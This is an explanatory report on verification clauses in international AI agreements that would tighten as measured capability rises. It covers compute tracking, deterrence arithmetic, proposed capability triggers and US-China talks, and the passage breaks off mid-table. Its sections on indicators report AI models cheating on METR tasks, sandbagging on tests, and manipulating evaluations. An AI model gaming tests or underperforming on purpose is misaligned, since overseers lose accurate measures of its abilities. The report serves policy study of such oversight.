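# Verification requirements that tighten automatically as evidence of AI capability accumulates

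## What would it mean for verification to tighten automatically, and why want it?

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would limit or oversee what governments and companies do with the technology, for instance by capping the size of the models they train. Verification lets each party check whether the others comply. A tightening clause makes those checks stricter, without a new negotiation, once measured AI capability crosses a level the parties agreed on in advance. As of December 2026, no known AI treaty contains one. The idea appears in proposals, and there are similar provisions in AI developers' safety policies and in older treaties on other subjects.

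Verification matters because a government may see an advantage in signing an agreement and then cheating. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. They assume violators with the resources of a state, and suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China would check on each other.

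### What inspectors could check

To train an AI model, developers use thousands of specialised chips in a data centre to run a long calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in that calculation (measured in FLOP), is a rough proxy for how capable and how risky the model will be. Because training requires so much hardware, inspectors have physical things to look for.

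Chips are the obvious place to start. Scher and Thiergart would track them through the supply chain rather than search for secret data centres, because few firms make the chips and developers may increasingly be able to spread one training run over many sites. If given access, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras in declared buildings. They could also check each chip's location remotely by timing its responses to servers around the world, but anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake those responses.

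Checking what the chips are doing is harder. One approach is compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of its chips' work and inspectors confirm as much of it as they can. The chip-hours left unconfirmed must be too few for a forbidden training run. To confirm an entry, inspectors might re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also restrict the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to serve text to users but too slow for the chips to join a large training run.

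Inspectors could also test the finished models. They would need proof that the model being tested is the one in use, and neither government would want to expose its secrets in the process. Secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved may help with that, but it doesn't improve the tests themselves, which are immature and may miss a dangerous ability even in an authentic model. Interviews and whistleblower protections need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to work for a wide range of claims.

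When Scher and Thiergart wrote, they judged that the vast majority of the technical methods needed years of research, though physical access could often stand in for missing technology. A treaty can require a stricter check at some future level of capability, but the parties can't carry it out if it depends on a device that nobody has built. They would have to pay for the tools early or accept more inspectors in more buildings.

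### The parts of a tightening clause

In an invented example, several governments agree to report every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and to admit inspectors to each declared data centre twice a year. They also agree that once anyone trains a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, the visits become monthly and inspectors may re-run a sample of the work. Training compute is the *indicator*, the measured quantity on which the clause depends, and 10²⁷ FLOP is the *trigger level*. The monthly visits and the re-running make up a *step*, one package of duties in a schedule that may contain several. The new duties begin after a *determination*, the formal finding, by whoever has the power to make it, that someone has crossed the trigger level.

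Only the link between the determination and the step that tightens verification is automatic. People still choose the indicator, take the measurements and make the determination, but they give up the right to decide again what follows from it. If a government can veto the determination, it keeps that right, and the clause amounts to renegotiation.

The example also doesn't specify who bears the new duties. If only the party that crossed the level does, the clause in effect penalises it for being ahead. If everyone does, a country with modest models has to open its data centres to inspection because of a rival's progress. Either rule can be defended, but governments will care which one is chosen.

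At a forum in Hong Kong, Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, warned that even a leading developer might not foresee when its model will exceed the agreed limits, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. If so, the parties will often determine that a model has crossed a limit only after it has done so. They would therefore want to set the trigger some way below the capability they fear.

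### Why a fixed standard can stop deterring

The reason for tightening comes out of a short calculation. Suppose a government is thinking of breaking the agreement. If it succeeds undetected it gains G. If inspectors catch it, it forfeits the gain and suffers a loss L through sanctions, broken trade or a rival's response. Let p be the detection probability, meaning the chance that inspectors discover the violation in time for others to respond, and count honest compliance as zero. Cheating then has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL. It stops paying when that value is zero or less, which rearranges to:

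p ≥ G / (G + L)

In the table, L stays at 4, in any unit, while G grows. The table shows the detection probability that deterrence requires and what cheating is worth under two fixed standards.

| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Detection probability required | Value of cheating if p stays at 0.2 | Value of cheating if p stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.4 | −3.2 |
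| 36 | 0.9 | 28 | 0 |

A standard that was just adequate at the start leaves a large reward for cheating by the last row. The numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured G or L for an AI agreement. What carries over to real cases is the direction: if capability raises the gain from cheating and the penalty stays put, any fixed standard short of certain detection eventually fails to deter. (How many inspections it takes to reach a given p is a separate problem.)

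On balance, greater capability probably raises the gain from building a model in secret. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists military uses from intelligence collection to targeting and command, and quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". The more capable a secret model is, the more it is worth for such work. However, a government that fears losing control of a very capable system has less to gain from building one in secret, where it cannot ask anyone for help. The argument for tightening holds only if the advantage grows faster than that danger.

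The case for tightening also assumes that penalties do not keep pace with the gains from cheating. If L rose to 144 while G rose to 36, a detection probability of 0.2 would still be enough, and the parties could leave inspection unchanged. But penalties depend on what other states are willing and able to inflict, and a cheat that has pulled far ahead may be harder to punish.

Even if payoffs stayed the same, verification would have to tighten somewhat to keep p from falling as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart count better algorithms and distributed training among the core difficulties of verification. With better algorithms, a developer needs fewer chip-hours to reach the same capability. A register that leaves a fixed number of chip-hours unconfirmed therefore allows a stronger secret model each year, and the same inspection effort yields a lower p.

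The calculation assumes that the drafters know the payoffs and that governments know p, and both assumptions may well fail. If the drafters believe G is 4 and design for p = 0.5, but a government privately puts its gain at 36, cheating is worth 16 to that government and the inspections will not stop it. A government also decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of p, which may be far below the true figure if it is confident that it can hide.

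The other parties must also impose the penalty. If they punish only half the violations they discover, the expected loss from being caught falls from 4 to 2, and the detection probability needed to offset a gain of 4 rises from one half to two thirds. If they never punish, only certain detection removes the incentive to violate.

The assumption that a government forfeits its gain when caught looks weakest for AI, because a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy and hide. If the government keeps what it built after being caught, the condition becomes p ≥ G/L. A gain of 1 then requires a detection probability of 0.25, a gain of 4 requires certain detection, and no amount of inspection is enough for a gain of 36. A stricter step therefore has to make detection both more likely and early enough for others to stop the training run.

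### Strict from the start, or renegotiated later

Instead of a tightening clause, the parties could adopt the strictest standard on the first day, or start with a mild one and agree to renegotiate when the technology has advanced.

The strict standard is simpler because it requires no indicator and no determination, and no one can get easier inspections by hiding how good its models are. But in the early years, governments would have to accept p = 0.9 in the table while 0.2 was still enough, and open sensitive sites to rivals for protection they did not yet need. Scher and Thiergart warn that compute monitoring may be politically difficult because of the access it requires, so fewer governments would probably sign. The strict standard suits a government that fears a rival's secret progress more than inspections of its own sites, particularly if it expects capability to rise so fast that inspections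 would be excessive for only a few years.

A mild standard with later talks is easy to sign, and the later negotiators will know more about the technology and the available tools. A tightening clause gives up some of that advantage. But later talks need the consent of the governments that the stricter terms would bind. Once the gain has grown to 36, a government that faces a detection probability of 0.2 can expect 28 from cheating, so it has a strong reason to stall. Delay therefore suits a government that expects to be ahead by then. It also suits one that doubts capability will rise much, since it sees no point in settling strict terms for a situation it thinks will never come.

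Under a tightening clause, the parties agree to the strict steps early, while they are still unsure who will lead, and carry them out only if AI reaches the trigger level. Governments with different expectations can sign the same text, one because it expects progress to stall and the strict steps never to begin, another because it is worried and expects them to begin soon. But the parties must pick an indicator that will still measure the right thing years later, and a bad choice is harder to fix than under a standard they renegotiate anyway. The clause also gives them a reason to hide or delay evidence of capability. It suits governments of roughly equal strength that are uncertain about the pace of progress. A clear leader gives up more by signing, because its own models would probably be the ones to cross the trigger level.

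### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the countries whose consent any such agreement would most need, have not got as far as verification. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that the two had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade consultations. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue it at a summit in Washington that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI, and said it would meet by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and their governments' accounts were similar apart from the vocabulary, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

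Neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, and says they are not arms control. In November, the incident channel lacked an agreed definition of an incident. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. That threshold would somewhat resemble a trigger level, but crossing it would lead to a message rather than an inspection, and it would be based on past events rather than measured capability.

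The agenda Chinese sources described for November came closer to the subject. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 on the coming talks, listed common standards for grading AI risks, a shared definition of "major risk", and rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. If two governments agreed on such grades, they would have some of the terms needed for a determination.

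It is unclear whether they have begun that work. A Chinese-language news report from Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said both sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November. In December, Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. It added that the two lead officials, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. That summit came a week before 27 November, so the apparent lack of a meeting there does not show whether the planned session took place. If it did, its results have not been established either.

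Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

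The political mood does not favour more. At the same summit Trump said that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation", Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount". Before the Shenzhen summit, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

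## Who has proposed capability triggers for AI agreements, and what would they set off?

Researchers, heads of government and the chief executive of an AI company have proposed what should happen once AI crosses an agreed level of capability. Most of the proposals would trigger a meeting or a limit on further development, and two would also put larger training runs under closer checks. A tightening clause would need a schedule of inspections that become stricter at successive levels of capability, and no publicly known proposal contains such a schedule.

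### A meeting of governments

The mildest proposed consequence, a meeting of states, has the broadest political support. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed a statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. They included the German chancellor, the prime ministers of Canada and Australia, and the president of the European Commission, but no American or Chinese leader. In the text, given in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they want United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

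They don't specify an indicator or level for the thresholds, or say who would determine that a model had crossed one. They also list verification as a separate task of the institution, so crossing a threshold would not by itself change any inspection.

A guaranteed meeting would still be useful, because no government could keep a new model off the agenda to avoid discussing it. But the governments would then have to negotiate any stricter terms, and the one with the most to gain from cheating would have the same reason to stall as it would under a mild standard that left stricter terms to later talks.

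Press reports in September also mentioned a framework by American and Chinese experts. Its text does not appear to be public, so whether it contains a capability trigger is unknown.

### A limit on development

George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expects the US-China talks to produce substance only after the two sides trust each other, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, takes the opposite view in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). She thinks the two governments can do without trust, and without agreeing on privacy or military use, because neither gains from losing control of its own AI systems.

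She proposes that they agree on warning signs in advance. Her examples include rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, unusual jumps in computing power, and sharp advances towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. When the signs show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, "specified development steps slow or pause" before anyone reaches it.

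She sets no numerical levels for the signs she lists, which matters because her condition compares how fast capability is advancing with the state of the safeguards. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to judge whether safeguards are keeping up, and a government that had to pause would dispute that judgement. The parties could reduce disputes by defining the condition in numbers. In a hypothetical version, development would pause if AI did more than half of a company's research while the company's monitoring caught less than 99% of planted violations. The parties would then have to agree on how to measure both.

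The most discussed proposal of this kind concerns American law rather than a treaty. It comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China. On 30 November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation. Three would apply to every new frontier model. The company would assess the model's risks, government or licensed testers would examine it, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. These checks would be strict from the start and would not tighten at any capability level.

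The other two principles contain capability triggers. One addresses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei suggests a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language news report from Diario TI.

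Under the last principle, regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI reported that a qualified agency would set the thresholds and that Amodei proposed no values. He prefers this to capping computing power. (On the same day OpenAI proposed limits on capability that could move as safeguards improve, Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported.)

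An earlier text from Anthropic did contain numbers. It was a confidential draft of the company's legislative proposal, which the news outlet Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government would block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These thresholds are based on harm rather than capability, so a regulator would have to predict the deaths a model might cause, and the company could always offer a lower estimate. With a capability test, the regulator can read the score the same day.

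It is less clear who would decide whether a trigger had been met under an international agreement. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, said that embedded evaluators could test whether a model under development had crossed agreed risk thresholds. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but China's rules don't give independent evaluators a continuing role inside companies during model development. China and the United States would have to create that role or rely on each other's regulators.

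*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a waiting period that might lengthen over time. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days afterwards, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would apply to any version substantially more capable than the last model to complete one, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. Legislators would set the wait at 10 days at first and possibly raise it to 90, because more capable models may have problems that short tests miss.

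That reasoning resembles the case for tightening verification, since the extra days would be used for testing. But legislators would decide on each increase themselves, and inspectors would gain time rather than access to more sites or records. The proposal also applies to companies under one legislature, which can change the number of days without asking a rival state.

### The dispute over Amodei's principles

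Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, calls the waiting period promising but would make it longer. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement in AI models, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland says it is generous to assume that the wait would cover every improvement.

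He disagrees with Amodei more fundamentally about international coordination and a pause. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

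Others worry that even a modest American slowdown would give China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without a leader to follow. They learn a good deal from American models, so their progress would also slow if American companies released fewer new ones. On these figures, it seems the United States could wait 60 to 90 days and keep its lead, but a slowdown of many years would probably lose it unless China slowed down too. So the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is mostly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe, which nobody knows.

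A second objection, to blocking models at a threshold, comes from Westover (2026). In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, he criticises rules that require a company to stop if it cannot convince auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. He argues that such rules may slow development too late, because stopping may take longer than anyone expected. They also miss dangers that arise before deployment, such as the theft of a company's algorithmic discoveries. Regulators could address the first problem by setting the threshold lower, which is how Wagman's early warning signs are meant to work.

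Lower thresholds would not address Westover's other point, that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore fall back on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Lifland agrees that contested judgements look unavoidable, but still prefers a government with the power to block models to companies that weigh the risks of their own products. That seems right for a domestic law, where a court or an agency can settle the matter, but rival states have no such authority over them unless they create one.

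Two of Lifland's colleagues, Larsen and Dean (2026), would avoid the judgement by limiting computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then shift chips away from research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on such research from January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration they expect from automated AI research by a year. They consider this insufficient by itself.

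Auditors can check a share of chip use without measuring a model's abilities, but they would still have to decide which research counts as making AI more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the same difficulty about Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, where the company itself decides which research counts as safety work.

Critics also suspect the company's motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) contrasts this with economist Alex Tabarrok's view that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the AI debate is public and many people are wary of the industry. Some of the principles also fit poorly with the accusation, since they would bind only frontier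 companies, let individual states impose stricter rules, and leave companies liable for harm even if they complied.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, supports the provisions on state law and liability but calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Critics have a stronger case against the leaked draft than against the essay, because a rule that blocks only models threatening a disaster would leave a developer free to do almost everything else.

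Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than any waiting period. They have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a ban also needs a trigger, because someone has to determine which models are too powerful to control, ideally before a developer finishes training them.

### Closer checks on larger training runs

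The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, as set out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), comes closest to a tightening clause. Training a model with more compute than a set threshold would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes, the bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could decide to pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

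Scholefield and colleagues give no figure for the threshold in their treaty summary, but they report the figures in earlier proposals for international agreements. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The highest figure is ten thousand times the lowest, so even if negotiators agreed to use training compute as the indicator, they would start with very different thresholds. None of the proposed figures exceeds the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

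Some of these proposals set more than one threshold. Bilge would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The rules tighten as compute rises, but they do so by limiting who may build a model rather than by increasing inspection. A joint laboratory might give governments a better view than any inspection, since their own staff could work there, but they would have to give up national development at that scale.

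The levels would also need revising as algorithms improve. Under Miotti and Wasil's proposal, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review them. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months, but states that had to agree on each one would be renegotiating almost constantly. The European Union leaves revision to its AI Office. That is quicker, but rival governments would have to trust such an agency to set the number that determines whose projects it audits.

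Above the threshold, the institutes would have to decide whether a model's risks justified a pause, but the tests they would rely on are weak. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the United Kingdom's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Righetti, a researcher they cite, says that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not necessarily make it dangerous, since it may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He wants tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help.

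Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. Who bears the burden of proof could matter more than the threshold, because an ambiguous test result would stop a developer that had to prove safety but let it continue if the institutes had to prove danger.

The stricter of the two proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until researchers can make it safe, potentially for decades. Under its example limits, governments would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of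 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The cluster limit supports the compute levels, as a rough calculation shows. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Sixteen H100s working at half that rate would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small cluster could therefore reach the range that needs approval, but completing a forbidden run would take years, or many such clusters linked together.

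The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governed the agreement. Scher and colleagues want as few parties as possible to have a say in changing it, so that it stays flexible. Revising it would be easier than revising a treaty among a hundred states, but changing the levels would still require two rivals to agree. To keep progress in algorithms from weakening the levels, the parties would also restrict research that makes AI more capable. They would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

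Inspection under this agreement would be heaviest at the beginning. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips while the parties developed tamper-resistant devices on the chips that would later allow fewer intrusive visits. Starting strict suits an agreement meant to stop capability from rising, which has less need for requirements that tighten as capability rises. The authors concede that advances in AI or in how developers build it would make the agreement less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also describe stages for building up to the full agreement, but these would be a timetable rather than a tightening clause unless measured capability triggered each stage.

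### What would follow without another decision

The table sorts the proposals by how much would happen once a trigger was met and how much people would still have to decide. Amodei's two triggers have separate rows.

| Proposal | What sets it off | What follows | What still needs a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | A capability threshold, not specified | A meeting of states | Anything the states then do |
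| Wagman | Warning signs that capability is outrunning safeguards | Specified development steps slow or pause | Whether safeguards are keeping up |
| Amodei, waiting period | A model with significantly greater capabilities | A wait of 60 to 90 days before it can help build more capable models | What counts as significant, and any longer wait |
| Amodei, thresholds | A capability level that an agency sets | Regulators may block the model | Whether safety has improved enough |
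| annawang | A model substantially more capable than the last one tested | A period of safety testing only | Any increase from 10 days towards 90 |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training compute above a threshold | Audits | Whether to pause development |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP, then 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitoring, then prohibition | Approval of each monitored run, and new levels |

Consequences tied to training compute require the least judgement, because an inspector can compare the number of operations used with the threshold in the agreement. When the trigger is a model's ability, the proposals require somebody to decide whether the increase was significant or the safeguards adequate, and a government that controls that decision can prevent the consequence.

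Even the two compute-based proposals differ from a tightening clause, because their checks apply to individual training runs. Under MIRI's draft, a company training a model with 10²³ FLOP would need its government's approval, and inspectors would monitor the run. The next run of that size would face the same checks, and advances in AI as a whole would not lead to more frequent inspections of other data centres. Under a tightening clause, the first such run could increase the duties on every later project, including smaller ones.

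The schedule is probably missing because people who think a capability could be catastrophic would rather stop or delay it than inspect it more closely. But a limit on development makes inspection more important. A secret model may give its owner a lead of a few months while rivals keep building, but if they have paused, the lead lasts as long as the pause. Cheating therefore becomes more rewarding during a pause, and deterring it requires a higher probability of detection.

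Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough to make compliance the better choice. A pause could fail that test from the start if inspections stayed the same. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If so, drafters could make the same trigger start both the pause and the stricter checks needed to enforce it.

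## Which measures of AI capability could serve as the trigger?

The trigger could be based on training compute, tests of dangerous abilities, time horizons, log-perplexity (a model's average error in predicting text), the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or serious incidents.

A good indicator would track the abilities that make a model dangerous, give inspectors enough warning, be something a rival government can check, be hard for a developer to manipulate, and still work once models are far better than today's. No candidate does well on all five criteria, and the ones that track dangerous abilities most closely tend to be the hardest to check.

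### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute as the trigger. The European Union's AI Act by default applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. California's 2025 frontier AI law sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

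The two laws also differ in how the number can change. The Commission can amend the European figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. In California a state agency reviews the definition every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them.

Compute gives the earliest warning of any indicator, because a developer has to reserve the chips before it starts training. It is also the easiest to check. Performing 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 H100 chips about 230 days at half their theoretical speed, and inspectors who track chips would be unlikely to miss a cluster of that size. Compute also has no ceiling above which it stops measuring growth.

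However, a model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI seems to have put more of its effort into post-training, in which a developer improves a model that has already learned to predict text, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems. If OpenAI had never built GPT-4.5, a trigger set between the two models' compute levels would have missed GPT-5.

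METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Inspectors who watched only compute would have seen nothing unusual in 2026.

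Better algorithms make training compute a worse measure of capability over time. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶, and a trigger fixed at 10²⁷ would come far too late. The drafters could write a falling threshold into the clause, but they would have to guess the pace of research years ahead.

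A developer can also deliberately stay under the compute threshold by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which uses compute after training rather than during it. The AI Act closes part of this gap by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating training data. Compute is still harder to cheat on than a test score, because every workaround except better algorithms needs chips.

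### Tests of dangerous abilities

Tests more directly measure the capabilities that the parties fear. A government worried about biological weapons could set the trigger at a certain score on questions about making them, or at a certain result in a trial with novices like the one Righetti wants. But a developer can test only a model that at least partly exists, so a test gives less warning than the reservation of a cluster of chips. A rival would also need access to the model and confidence that the developer had not deliberately held back its performance (sandbagging).

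Tests also stop tracking progress once models reach the top scores. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research. Models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR noted in an updated version. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A treaty whose trigger depended on those tests would have had no useful measurements left within a few years of signature, when the parties most needed them.

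### Time horizons

A time horizon has no maximum score. To estimate one, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The result provides some evidence of a model's ability to work alone on hacking or AI research, but very little about its ability in biology.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. A trigger set at four hours would have applied to that model if measured at the 50% rate, but not at 80%.

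Treaty drafters would do better to use METR's 80% time horizon than its 50% horizon, because the 80% estimate is more precise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, for the best public models of early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61, and the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half, with a range from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. The top of the range is twelve times the bottom for the 50% horizon and about three times for the 80% horizon. METR found very similar trends in both, so drafters would lose little by using the 80% horizon.

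Even a careful estimate can need correction later. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this to 12. If a treaty had set its trigger at 13 hours, inspectors might have begun stricter visits because of an error.

Cheating by models is a larger problem. Metavert reports that METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. By June 2026, METR had published three readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. If the trigger were set at 40 hours, a working week, the first reading would fall well below it and the other two well above it.

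The parties could agree on the scoring rule in advance, but it isn't obvious which rule they should choose. Counting a cheated run as a failure makes sense if they want to know how much a model can do without cheating. If they are worried about losing control of the model, cheating on a test is more alarming than failing it.

METR already considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It could add longer ones, but timing one person on a single 270-hour task takes almost seven working weeks. It would also have to keep the tasks secret so that developers could not train on them, while rival governments would want to see them before accepting a result.

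### Log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an indicator that the company had long used internally. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* presents his argument and reports years of measurements that developers normally keep private.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is its average error over a text of T tokens:

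log-perplexity = −(1/T) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Lower scores are better, so a model crosses a trigger level when its score falls below it. The table gives Pachocki's figures, all measured on text that OpenAI kept out of training. The middle column converts each figure into perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as unsure. The conversion assumes the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual.

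| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
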